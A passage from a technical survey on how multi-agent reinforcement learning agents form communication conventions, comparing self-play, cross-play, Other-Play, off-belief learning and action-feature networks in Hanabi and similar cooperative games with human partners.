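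Andreas Blume and colleagues tested signalling games of this kind in the laboratory in *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games* (1998). Their subjects played repeatedly with messages that had no meaning at the start. When senders and receivers wanted the same outcome, the messages gained meaning through use. People can therefore learn an arbitrary code, but they need some rounds of play, whereas a partner who already shares the labels and the expectation can succeed on the first turn.

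### Likeness, word meaning and taught conventions

People may expect a signal to mean the thing it resembles. Someone who holds up a blue card to ask for a blue ball can hope that a person who shares no language with them will understand. Resemblance becomes ambiguous when the objects have several features. A card with a blue circle resembles a blue square in color and a red circle in shape, so the receiver has to guess which feature counts.

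A word's ordinary meaning doesn't depend on likeness. The word "blue" does not look blue, and it helps only a listener who knows English. Expectations based on word meaning are strong among people who share a language but can mislead anyone else. An English speaker may not realize that "Gift" on a German bottle means poison. In Say-Select, likeness and word meaning both link Alice's "1" to the ball marked 1. A player who sees the "1" written down can match its shape to the figure on the ball, and a player who hears it can rely on knowing the word.

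Some conventions have to be taught. A community of Hanabi players on the website hanab.live publishes and teaches a system called the H-Group conventions. In one of its techniques, the finesse, a player hints at one card and the partner responds by playing a different one, whose position in the hand the system fixes in advance. A newcomer who understood only the literal meaning of the hint would have no reason to play that other card.

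*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) examined 193 plays from the site that fit this pattern. Based only on the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Across all their plays, even partners with almost no recorded games together beat the literal odds by nearly as much as other partners did, as one would expect if they had learned the system beforehand. Few outsiders would guess the convention these players share, so an agent that follows it could be an excellent partner for them but still baffle a beginner.

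Some expectations don't fit any of these headings. In Say-Select, people use Alice's interest in scoring points to infer that a repeated number means "quit", although repeating a number neither resembles quitting nor means "quit" in English.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

The self-play score is the easiest to obtain and the least informative about conventions. It shows whether two agents can do the task with the code they learned together. A low score suggests poor learning or a defective code, but agents could get a perfect score with any of the relabelled codes. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* reports that a method called SPARTA averages 24.61 out of 25 points in Hanabi self-play, but that score doesn't show how well SPARTA would play with a new partner.

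A drop in score in cross-play between seeds shows that the runs differ in some convention. But, as Fukushima and Puphal point out, it does not show which convention differs, when the agents used it, or whether people share it.

Varying the seed is also a narrow test, because every run uses the same program. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* tested how much this matters for Other-Play, a training method meant to stop agents from relying on arbitrary labels. The researchers wrote 22 versions that differed in details such as the type of neural network and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds in Yokai, a cooperative memory game. They dropped the 11 versions that did poorly in self-play. Among the other 11, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points in cross-play and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

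For that method and game, changing the seed made the test about as hard as changing the program did. Cross-play scores tended to cluster around several separate values, so a test with only a few seeds could miss some of them. The result is also not evidence about people, since every agent in the experiment came from the same training method.

A convention can be perfectly reproducible without being one that people expect. If a quirk in a program made every run of Say-Select end in the shifted code, self-play and cross-play would both give the maximum score. But a person in Bob's place who heard "1" would pick up ball 1 and, if only balls 2 and 5 were good, lose a point. In practice, some neural networks trained on a card-guessing game consistently choose the card least like the hint.

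### Reading the code directly

Researchers can find out which code an agent uses by recording the action it takes after each signal. This is simple in Say-Select because Bob sees at most the last two numbers. There are 5 possible situations after Alice's opening and 25 after later turns, so a list of 30 actions describes everything he does when he is not exploring. Researchers can then give people the same 30 situations and compare their answers with Bob's actions, instead of relying on their own opinion about which code is intuitive.

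Hanabi has too many situations to list, so researchers have to group them. Fukushima and Puphal did this for human games and for agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that starts from the literal content of hints and adds interpretation in stages, called levels. Their grouping shows where people and agents agree and where they differ, which a cross-play score could not do. People and the level-5 agents both often played a card that their partner had just hinted by colour. These plays made up 29% of human plays and 40% of the agents'. Plays made just after a colour hint to a *different* card, as in the finesse, accounted for 2.6% of human plays but only 0.3% of the agents'.

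How often a pattern occurs is a poor guide to how much the agents depend on it. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped the level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint to it, the average score fell only from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. Fukushima and Puphal also blocked eight kinds of play one at a time, and the drops in score added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, because the agents could no longer replace one kind with another.

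### Play with imitations of people

Testing with people is slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2) replaces them with programs trained to play Hanabi like people. The training data came from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, all by players who used H-Group conventions. Training began with behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the human player's next action.

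The clones were brittle. In situations that rarely came up in the data they made mistakes, and the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games. The designers therefore trained them further by self-play, with a penalty based on the KL divergence that kept them close to the original clone. If λ is the regularisation weight, the quantity to minimise is

(1 − λ) × (self-play loss) + λ × KL(clone ‖ new policy)

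where the self-play loss is the usual training objective for earning reward. The share of zero-score games fell to 0.1% or less for the two-player agents, and to 0.34% or less for the three-player agents, whose clones had scored zero in at least 66% of games.

The designers then checked whether the improved agents, which they call human proxies, still played like people. On games kept out of training, the two-player proxies' most probable action matched the human's 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points below the clones they came from. They also gave hints about as often as people did. Without the penalty, further training produced agents that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

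Entrants can train on 3,079 released games and then get a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The proxies stay on the designers' server so that nobody can train against them. The table shows the designers' first results. Each score is a method's average over games with the proxies, except in the last row, which shows how the proxies themselves score.

| Agent | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean |
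|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (no human data) | 21.04 | 22 | not tested |
| Agent trained to partner a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| Agent trained to partner many self-play agents | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play with a KL penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
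| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games. The designers trained the ordinary self-play agent with a single seed, so its score reflects whichever convention that run reached. The gap between Other-Play's median of 19 and its mean of 13.91 suggests that many of its games went well but others went very badly.

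In a second part of the challenge, agents predict a human player's next move. In the two-player game, the agent trained to copy the released games was the best entrant at prediction but the worst at playing with the proxies. Off-belief learning was worse at prediction but came first in play. An agent can copy most human moves and still fail when its own mistakes lead to a position that the people in its data never reached. It can also be a good partner without choosing exactly the move a person would make.

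A high score with the proxies shows that an agent can cooperate with something close to H-Group play, but not that a beginner would understand the agent, because the proxies learned from people who had studied a system. The proxies may also be easier partners than the people they imitate. Fukushima and Puphal report that clones of human players keep the conventions people share with the off-belief agents but lose the specifically human ones, such as the finesse. If the AH2AC2 proxies have the same weakness, an agent that never learned the finesse would lose fewer points with them than with the real players. The designers say that the proxies still need testing in games with people.

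### Play with people

Only games with people can show directly whether an agent's signals make sense to them. Some evidence suggests that the proxies are a useful guide. Treutlein and colleagues cite earlier work in which Other-Play did better than ordinary self-play with human partners in Hanabi, and the two methods come in the same order in the AH2AC2 results. Hu and Sadigh also paired people with their own Hanabi agents, which they had trained under language instructions.

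The result depends on who takes part. A test with experienced H-Group players would measure whether an agent fits a taught system, while a test with beginners who know only the rules would measure whether its conventions are intuitive. Averaging the two groups' results could hide a large difference between them.

People also learn during the experiment. Someone who plays ten games of Say-Select with a partner who uses the shifted code may lose points in the first game, spot the pattern and do well in the other nine. Their average score would then show that the code is easy to learn, even if nobody expected it. To measure what people expect, researchers need each person's response to the first few signals, before any reward has shown whether the guess was right.

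## Methods without human information: symmetry, literal reading and varied partners

Researchers can try to keep arbitrary codes out of an agent without collecting data from people, using only the game's rules, its rewards and computer-generated partners. Much of this work aims at zero-shot coordination, in which agents from separate training runs have to play well together the first time they meet. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning method several designers should all use when they train agents separately for the same game. The designers can agree on a method in advance, but not on names for the game's states and actions.

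### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, relies on the symmetries of the game. A symmetry is a relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. Suppose a robot has to reach the centre of a square room. If a programmer flips the map from left to right and swaps the commands "left" and "right", the robot faces the same problem as before.

Ordinary self-play searches for the joint policy with the highest score J(π¹, π²). Other-Play searches for the one that maximises

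J_OP(π) = average over all φ in Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, and φ(π²) is the second player's policy after the relabelling φ. In practice, the program picks a random relabelling for each player at the start of every training game and uses it to translate everything that player sees and does. One player's "red" may be the other's "blue", and neither player can tell. A code scores well only if it still works when the two players' labels differ.

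Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same one, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9.

Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1 in training. But agents from two separate runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. Other-Play exposes this weakness during training. If a policy always pulls lever 3, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and the policy's value is 0.11 there too. The 0.9 lever has no twin, so every relabelling leaves it where it is. A policy that pulls it with probability p, and otherwise pulls one of the nine, has the value

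0.9p² + (1 − p)² / 9

which is highest when p is 1. In an experiment with 30 seeds, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs.

The agents gave up a tenth of a point to make a choice that any unfamiliar partner using the same method would also make. This choice resembles a focal point, since the 0.9 lever stands out from the rest.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 relabellings, but its ranks are not, because every stack must run from 1 to 5. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a strong self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). In some versions, the network also had to predict whether each card in the agent's hand was playable, safe to discard or unknown. They trained 12 agents for each version, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

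| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Ordinary SAD agents lost more than 21 points when they changed partners. Other-Play recovered over half of that with almost no loss in self-play. Card prediction alone did slightly better, although it has nothing to do with symmetry, so arbitrary use of colours was only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards.

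One of the ordinary agents hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-Play eliminates such rules because they single out a colour, but an odd rule can survive if it treats all the colours alike. For example, one Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play also does not decide whether colour hints should mark cards to play and rank hints cards to keep, or the reverse, because relabelling the colours cannot turn a colour into a rank.

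Hu and colleagues also tested their agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, without being told anything about either. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include points from games in which they lost all three lives, which the usual rules would score as 0. That happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. On the same deck of cards, the Other-Play agent did better 15 times, worse 3 times and equally well twice.

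This is good evidence that people found one agent easier to play with than the other, but weaker evidence about Other-Play itself, since the experiment used only one agent of each kind and the two could have differed in other ways. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in seed. It scored less than half of that with people, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to how well it would do with human partners.

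### Ties between equally good policies

Relabelling does not always leave a single best policy. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game with two levers. The players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other pulled. Because the levers are interchangeable and so are the players, the players can only choose at random in the first round, which earns 0 on average.

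If they match, they can guarantee matching again if both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. If they don't match, they have to choose at random again. Both policies are therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, the best possible Other-Play score, so the objective doesn't favor repeating over switching.

After a successful first round, an agent that repeats and an agent that switches always pull different levers, so together they average −0.5. If training produced each policy half the time, the average cross-play score would be 0, no better than pulling levers at random in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues found that separate runs did learn incompatible policies, and they suggest that the same flaw may explain why plain Other-Play agents still lost more than 8 points in Hanabi cross-play.

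Treutlein and colleagues fix this by having each designer train several policies and keep the one that comes first in a shared ranking. A neural network with random weights, generated from a fixed seed, produced the ranking by assigning a number to each possible course of the game. To keep labels from affecting the ranking, the program first replaced them with numbers showing the order in which they appeared. When designers could choose from up to 32 policies, cross-play scores came close to the maximum. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this method is optimal for the problem Hu and colleagues posed.

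They still consider it unsatisfactory, because the designers have to share the random network. Sharing it is also an arbitrary convention, which the designers settle before training. A ranking that favoured simple rules would be easier to defend, and could justify repeating over switching.

In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, ranking cannot help because all the policies that score best under Other-Play require one particular player to switch levers after a mismatch, and the choice of player looks arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random again, but Other-Play never learns that policy. They propose that designers should be able to share general ideas but no code, parameters or seeds, and admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

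### Wider symmetries

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, tried to make Other-Play remove more conventions by giving it more relabellings. An ordinary symmetry has to preserve all the rules of the game. An expected return symmetry only has to turn every optimal policy into another optimal policy. (The definition covers policies that try every action, with better actions more likely, so that unusual situations count too.)

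In the smallest example, two players earn a point immediately if both choose the first action, or one step later if both choose the second. Swapping the actions is not an ordinary symmetry, because it changes when the reward arrives. But the total reward is the same, and two training runs could easily settle on different actions. The wider definition includes this swap, so Other-Play can prepare an agent for a partner who learned to choose the other action.

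Programmers don't need to know these symmetries in advance. The program trains several agents by self-play, searches for relabellings under which the agents still score well, and uses those relabellings for Other-Play. Muglich and colleagues tested this in Hanabi with five agents per method.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
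| Other-Play with the 120 colour relabellings | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned relabellings did far better, even though there were only 11 of them. The score in the middle row is well below the 15.32 that Hu and colleagues obtained with the same colour symmetries and a different underlying learner, so the benefit of Other-Play depends a good deal on the learner it is added to.

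Results were much worse in OvercookedV2, a game in which two cooks must prepare the right dish but share only some of the information. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81, so the gap between them narrowed mostly because the agents became worse at the game.

The wider symmetries do not solve the two-lever game either, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns repeating into switching. The problem disappears with three levers, because only repeating is certain to work after a match. Switching would leave two levers to choose between. After a mismatch, both players can choose the third lever, as in Crawford and Haller's game.

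### Other-Play and the same-number code

Other-Play would remove the intuitive code from Say-Select along with the other codes. Bob's reward depends on which ball he picks, and the rules don't connect Alice's "1" with ball 1. A symmetry can therefore shuffle the five numbers and the five balls independently, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 relabellings.

Suppose Alice and Bob use the same-number code under these conditions. Alice wants ball 1 and says "1", but Bob may receive this as "4" because of the relabelling. He then reaches for the ball he knows as ball 4, which is the one she meant only one time in five. He would do as well by guessing. The shifted code and the other 118 simple codes have the same success rate.

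Relabelling the numbers doesn't change whether a number is repeated, so Alice and Bob could still agree that repeating means "quit". But they could just as well agree that repeating means "pick another ball" and changing the number means "quit". This leaves Other-Play with the same kind of tie as in the two-lever game.

The outcome is different if the programmer permits only relabellings that move each number together with its ball, so that anyone who swaps "1" and "2" must also swap balls 1 and 2. Of the 120 simple codes, only the same-number code is unchanged by all 120 of these relabellings. The shifted code, for example, changes under that swap, because its rule that "1" means ball 2 becomes a rule that "2" means ball 1, which conflicts with the original rule that "2" means ball 3.

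So Other-Play can find the code that people expect only if the programmer has already decided that each number belongs with the ball marked with it, which the rules do not specify.

### Off-belief learning

Other-Play removes codes that depend on labels. Off-belief learning, published in 2021 by several of the same researchers, limits what an agent can infer from its partner's past actions. During training, the agent treats those actions as if a fixed base policy, π₀, had produced them, but assumes that future actions will follow the policy it is currently learning.

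At level 1, the base policy acts at random. Suppose that before anyone has played a card, a player hints "blue", indicating one card in the partner's hand. In ordinary self-play, the pair may have come to use such hints only for blue 1s. The partner then succeeds every time it plays the card, so its Q-value for playing after a blue hint rises.

Off-belief learning breaks this link by changing the cards used in the update. As Fukushima and Puphal explain, the program draws a new hidden state from those that would be likely if the base policy had chosen all the past actions. This replaces the partner's actual habit of hinting blue 1s with the behavior of a random player, who would hint "blue" for a blue 4 as readily as for a blue 1. Three of the ten blue cards are 1s, so, leaving aside the cards in view, playing the hinted card succeeds about three times in ten.

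A level-1 agent therefore learns to read hints literally. Playing a card known only to be blue would be reckless, but if the opening hint is "1", every card it indicates is certain to be playable. Such a policy is called grounded, meaning that it infers from a partner's action only what the rules guarantee.

Level 2 replaces the random base policy with the level-1 agent. Because the level-1 agent does not hint at random, a level-2 agent can infer something from which hint the level-1 agent chose, as well as from the hint's content. Each later level builds on the previous one in the same way. Every level has a definite starting point, which makes separate runs less likely to develop different codes.

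This procedure helps little when there is no guaranteed meaning to start from. If Alice chooses her numbers in Say-Select at random, Bob can learn nothing about the balls from them, so a level-1 Bob would ignore them. Alice would then have no reason to prefer one number to another, and level 2 could only build on accidental preferences. Muglich and colleagues report a similar failure in the three-lever game, where agents that assume a random partner end up choosing at random. Other-Play and off-belief learning also fail in hint-guess, a card game whose hints have no guaranteed meaning.

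### Measuring the convention gap

Hanabi is a better case for off-belief learning because its hints do have a literal meaning. In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal compared the method's five levels with human players, using a measure called the convention gap. Whenever a player plays a card, a program calculates the exact probability that the card will fail and cost a life. It uses the cards in view and everything that the hints have established about the player's whole hand, including what they rule out. Then, over many plays,

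convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

in percentage points. For example, level-5 agents often play a card immediately after a colour hint to it. By the literal content of the hints, 41.1% of these plays should fail. Only 0.8% do, so the gap is 40.3 points.

A positive gap does not prove there is a convention. Fukushima and Puphal point out that a partner who tends to hint playable cards will also produce a positive gap. Conventions can exist even when the gap is near zero, if gains in some situations cancel losses in others.

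The human data came from 9,017 plays in 425 games by 155 players on hanab.live. The overall figures for the agents come from an earlier study by Fukushima and two other colleagues, in which the gap rose at every level. The last two rows of the table overlap with some of the rows above them.

| When the player plays the card | Level 1 | Level 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plays | 1.57 | 21.68 | 26.16 |
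| Just after a colour hint to it | 1.0 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Just after a rank hint to it | 3.7 | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| Some time after a hint to it | 1.3 | 6.4 | 16.8 |
| With no hint to it, as the newest card | −13.9 | 23.5 | 48.8 |
| Just after a colour hint to another card | – | 13.7 | 61.3 |
| Just after a rank hint to another card | – | 10.3 | 41.1 |

The gap is close to zero overall at level 1, as it should be if the agents read hints literally. By level 5, plays made right after a colour hint account for 75% of the gap. In effect, the agents have learned, without seeing any human games, that a colour hint means "play this card", which is the convention that Hu and Sadigh describe among experienced players. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing cards that hints had identified only by colour, the agents' average score fell by 5.77 points.

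The negative figure for unhinted cards at level 1 means that these plays failed more often than chance would predict. The positive figure at level 5 suggests that the agents had begun to infer something from not receiving a hint, since the partner might have acted if the newest card were unsafe to play.

To measure how closely people and agents agree, Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays into 21 situations that occurred often enough in both groups. In 11 of these, the human gap was larger than that of any level. In the other ten, which they treat as the shared conventions, people and agents differed by an average of 15.9 points at level 1 and 4.1 at level 2. Level 5 was not significantly closer to people than level 2, so one step beyond literal reading was enough for most of the agreement in those ten situations. The ten leave out the situations where people were furthest above the agents, so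 they are weak evidence of how similar the two groups are overall.

The largest disagreement concerns indirect hints such as the finesse, which call for a card other than the one they indicate. Level-5 agents hardly ever made such plays, and no level came near the human gap. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that this follows from how the levels work. At the lowest level, a hint about one card conveys only what a random player's hint would, and nothing at later levels leads the agents to treat it as a message about a different card. This is one interpretation, but their other analyses indicate that adding more levels of reasoning would not by itself close the difference.

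People could have learned these conventions from the H-Group community, and the timing fits this. The human gap was already 18.3 points in the first five turns, compared with 6.8 for level 5, although the two gaps were nearly equal at their mid-game peaks. A second set of 1,858 human games, from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, gave a gap of 27.62 and almost the same pattern across situations, but its players came from the same community. The figures describe people who have studied conventions, and beginners might be much closer to level 1 or 2.

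Nor does a larger gap mean better play. Level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points per game, while the people in the main sample averaged 18.52.

### Training with varied partners

An agent could also learn many conventions and work out which one its partner is using. Researchers usually start by training a population of pairs by self-play, each pair with its own convention. They then train a new agent with partners from this population, so that it learns to adapt to them.

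This requires time to observe the partner. Treutlein and colleagues note that in the one-round lever game, an agent trained with a population of self-play agents can do no better than pull one of the nine better levers at random. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population in Hanabi, but this did not produce agents that could play with partners from outside their training.

A population also has to contain enough conventions, and training each pair is expensive. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use relabelling to multiply the partners they have. In Hanabi, a single partner that uses red hints in a special way can stand in for others that use blue or green in the same way. The adaptive agent sees the game through a random relabelling φ, while the partner plays as usual:

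maximise the average over partners π_j and relabellings φ of J(φ(π_A), π_j)

where π_A is the adaptive agent's policy. This looks much like the Other-Play objective, but the partner's policy is now fixed. Other-Play pushes both players to abandon conventions that depend on labels, whereas here the partner keeps its convention and the agent has to cope with every version of it. Hammond and colleagues report that this raised Hanabi scores with unfamiliar partners by up to 17%. They expect little benefit when the original partners don't use label-dependent conventions, because relabelling would then hardly change their behaviour.

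Partners may be able to adapt too. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares this to two strangers who each speak several languages. If one always follows the other's first choice, they may end up conversing in a language that neither speaks well. They would do better to try a few and settle on the best one they share.

Their method, ConventionPlay, trains agents in three steps:

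1. Self-play with different seeds produces partners that each stick to one convention.
2. Further agents learn to adapt to these partners, but each trains with only some of them and so can follow only some of the conventions.
3. The final agent trains with both groups. It has to find out whether a partner can adapt, and to which conventions.

The first test was a repeated game in which partners try to choose matching actions. Sriraman and colleagues measured efficiency, the score as a percentage of the best possible score with the same partner. The comparison agent had trained only with the fixed partners from step 1.

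| Conventions | Test partner | Comparison agent | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | fixed | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Equal payoffs | adaptive | 85.8 | 89.8 |
| Unequal payoffs | fixed | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Unequal payoffs | adaptive | 65.4 | 75.2 |
| Unequal payoffs | a copy of itself | 70.6 | 60.4 |

The second test was a game in which two players have to meet at one of several landmarks. When the landmarks differed in value and the partners were adaptive, ConventionPlay reached 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for the best alternative. The agent headed for the most valuable landmark, saw whether its partner followed, and gave way if it did not.

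ConventionPlay helped mainly when some conventions had higher payoffs than others. All the perfect codes in Say-Select have the same payoff, so the equal-payoff results are the relevant ones, and in those the gains were small or absent. When payoffs were unequal, the agents did relatively badly with copies of themselves, perhaps because both tried to lead. The evaluation used three seeds, two simple games and no human partners.

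### What it costs to find out a partner's code

Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive agent may score lower with a given partner than an agent trained only for that partner, because it must use some of its moves to find out whom it is playing with. The size of this loss depends on how many conventions are possible and how quickly the agent can identify the right one from its mistakes.

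In a signalling game with five states, the sender uses a fixed code that the receiver does not know, and the receiver learns only whether each act was right. If the sender repeats the first signal until the receiver gets it right, the receiver makes two wrong guesses on average, since the right act is equally likely to be any of the five tried. The next signal has four possible meanings left, so it takes 1.5 wrong guesses on average, and the remaining three take 1, 0.5 and 0. Learning the whole code therefore takes five wrong guesses on average.

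A receiver who expected the right code from the start would make no wrong guesses. Learning the code is harder still in Say-Select, because a wrong guess can lose a point and a good ball picked by accident looks like a correct guess. A game with only two or three good balls offers few chances to learn, so an adaptive Bob would probably need several games with the same Alice.

He could shorten the search by trying the more plausible codes first. But if his training partners used all 120 simple codes equally often, the same-number code would be no more plausible to him than any other. An adaptive agent can eventually follow a human partner, but people would still have to put up with mistakes they would not expect from another person.

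### Adding a cue that both players can see

Sometimes symmetry leaves players with no basis for choosing one option over another. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, isolated this problem in a game where two players have to choose the same one of five cards. They can point at cards for seven steps, and then each chooses privately. Each player sees the cards in a different random order and with different colours, so rules such as "take the red one" or "take the one on the left" don't help.

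Self-play agents trained without the relabelling coordinated perfectly with the partners they had trained with, but only at chance level with partners from other runs. Other-Play agents were at chance with both, because the relabelling had removed every arbitrary rule without providing a replacement.

People in this position could watch each other's eyes. Benintendi and colleagues imitate this with a method called MATE, which builds on Other-Play. Each agent's neural network has an attention map, a grid of weights showing which parts of the image it is attending to. At every step, MATE passes each agent's map from the previous step to its partner, translated into the partner's order of cards. It also trains each agent to attend to the objects that its partner will attend to next. A detector identifies the relevant objects during training, so that agents cannot satisfy this requirement by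 attending to the same patch of background.

In tests with 48 seeds, MATE agents chose the same card 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% of the time with partners from other runs. All the parts were necessary. Without Other-Play, the agents formed private conventions and did no better than chance with partners from other runs. They also stayed at chance if they could not see each other's attention, or if the training did not tie attention to objects.

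MATE also had the highest cross-play scores in two larger games. In one, where agents must collect apples together before time runs out, MATE scored 0.446 against 0.229 for ordinary self-play. In OvercookedV2, it scored 132.2, compared with 116.8 for Other-Play and 125.3 for a method that makes agents act more randomly during training. MATE's lead over the latter method is small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. The two cooks' views of the kitchen overlapped only about two thirds of the time, which limited what they could learn from each other's attention.

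Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with other AI agents and left open whether people could use the signal. A camera could follow a human partner's gaze, but the person couldn't read a network's attention map unless the program displayed it. Say-Select doesn't allow this kind of help because Bob is blindfolded. Alice cannot show him which ball she is looking at, so he has only her numbers to go by.

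## Networks that compare the signal with the object

A newcomer can connect Alice's "1" with the ball marked 1 only because they share a number. Other-Play can use that link only if the programmer writes it into the symmetries, and off-belief learning does not use it at all. Another approach describes each action to the learner in the same terms as the things it observes, so that it can learn to use the resemblance.

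In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a shopper who wants strawberries but shares no language with the shop assistant. The shopper waves a red hat, and the assistant understands because strawberries are red too. They argue that agents trained by ordinary self-play would be just as likely to wave the red hat to ask for blueberries. An action feature is a property, such as colour or number, that describes an action or the object it involves. Here the hat's colour is a feature of the shopper's action, and it matches the colour of the fruit.

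### The hint-guess game

To study such cases, Ma and colleagues designed a card game called hint-guess. A hinter and a guesser each have five cards, and both can see all ten. Every card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. The program deals the cards at random, with repeats allowed, and picks one of the guesser's cards as the target, which it reveals only to the hinter. The hinter shows one of their own cards, and the guesser then picks one of their own. Both players earn 1 if the guesser's pick has the same number and letter as the target, and 0 otherwise. The program shuffles the order in which each player sees the cards, so the players cannot use card positions as a code.

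The rules do not link any hint to a particular target, and all nine kinds are equally likely in both hands. A code such as "show a copy of the target if you have one" therefore has 9! = 362,880 relabelled versions that work just as well.

A guesser who picks at random is right about 29% of the time, close to the chance level of 28% that Ma and colleagues give. The rate is above 20% because the hand may contain copies of the target. A guesser who ignores the hint and picks the kind of card they have most of would be right 37% of the time. Even a perfectly coordinated pair would be right only about 92% of the time, because the hinter sometimes has fewer kinds of card than the guesser and cannot give each of the guesser's kinds its own hint.

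Ma and colleagues also tested agents in four scenes with two cards per player. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Scene | Hinter's cards | Guesser's cards | Target | Expected hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2B, 3A | 2B, 1C | 2B | 2B |
| Shared feature | 1A, 3C | 1B, 2C | 1B | 1A |
| Mutual exclusivity | 1B, 3C | 1B, 2A | 2A | 3C |
| Both combined | 1C, 3C | 1B, 2A | 2A | 3C |

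In the mutual exclusivity scene, 3C has nothing in common with the target. But if the target were 1B, the hinter would have shown 1B, so 3C must mean the other card. The combined scene needs one more step because the hinter has no copy of 1B. The hinter would show 1C for 1B, since the two are similar, so 3C must again mean 2A.

### What goes into the network

The agents learned by Q-learning, with a neural network in place of the table. The plainest design was a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP):

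Q = MLP(O₁, …, Oₙ)

Each O is a list of digits describing one card that the player observes. The player observes the ten cards in the two hands, plus the target if it is the hinter or the hint if it is the guesser. The network outputs Q, a list of estimated values, one for each action. It receives no description of the actions, which are only positions in its output, so, like Bob's table in Say-Select, it cannot compare an action with a signal.

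The design that Ma and colleagues favour takes one action at a time and puts its description in with the observations:

Q_k = MLP(Mean(Attention(O₁, …, Oₙ, A_k)))

Here A_k describes the card that action k would show or pick, in the same format as the observed cards, and Q_k is the estimated value of that action. "Attention" is a layer that compares every card in the input with every other, "Mean" averages the results, and the MLP turns the average into a single value. The program repeats this calculation for each available action. Training took about eight hours per run, compared with two for the other designs.

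The comparison multiplies two cards' lists digit by digit and adds the results. Each list has three digits for the number and three for the letter, so 2B is 010 010 and 2C is 010 001. The total for 2B and 2C is 1, because they share a number. Two copies of 2B give 2, while 2B and 3C give 0. Before comparing the lists, the layer transforms each one using weights learned during training. Training therefore determines which resemblances affect an action's value, and whether they raise or lower it.

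### Two groups of agents

Ma and colleagues trained each design with 20 seeds.

| Network | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Recurrent network, which reads the cards one by one | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Attention, observations only | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Attention, with a linear formula for action values | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Attention, with actions as input | 0.76 | 0.37 |
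| – "similar" group only | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| – "dissimilar" group only | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The plain network learned the game well, but its agents did no better than chance with partners from other runs. Adding attention to the observations alone did not help.

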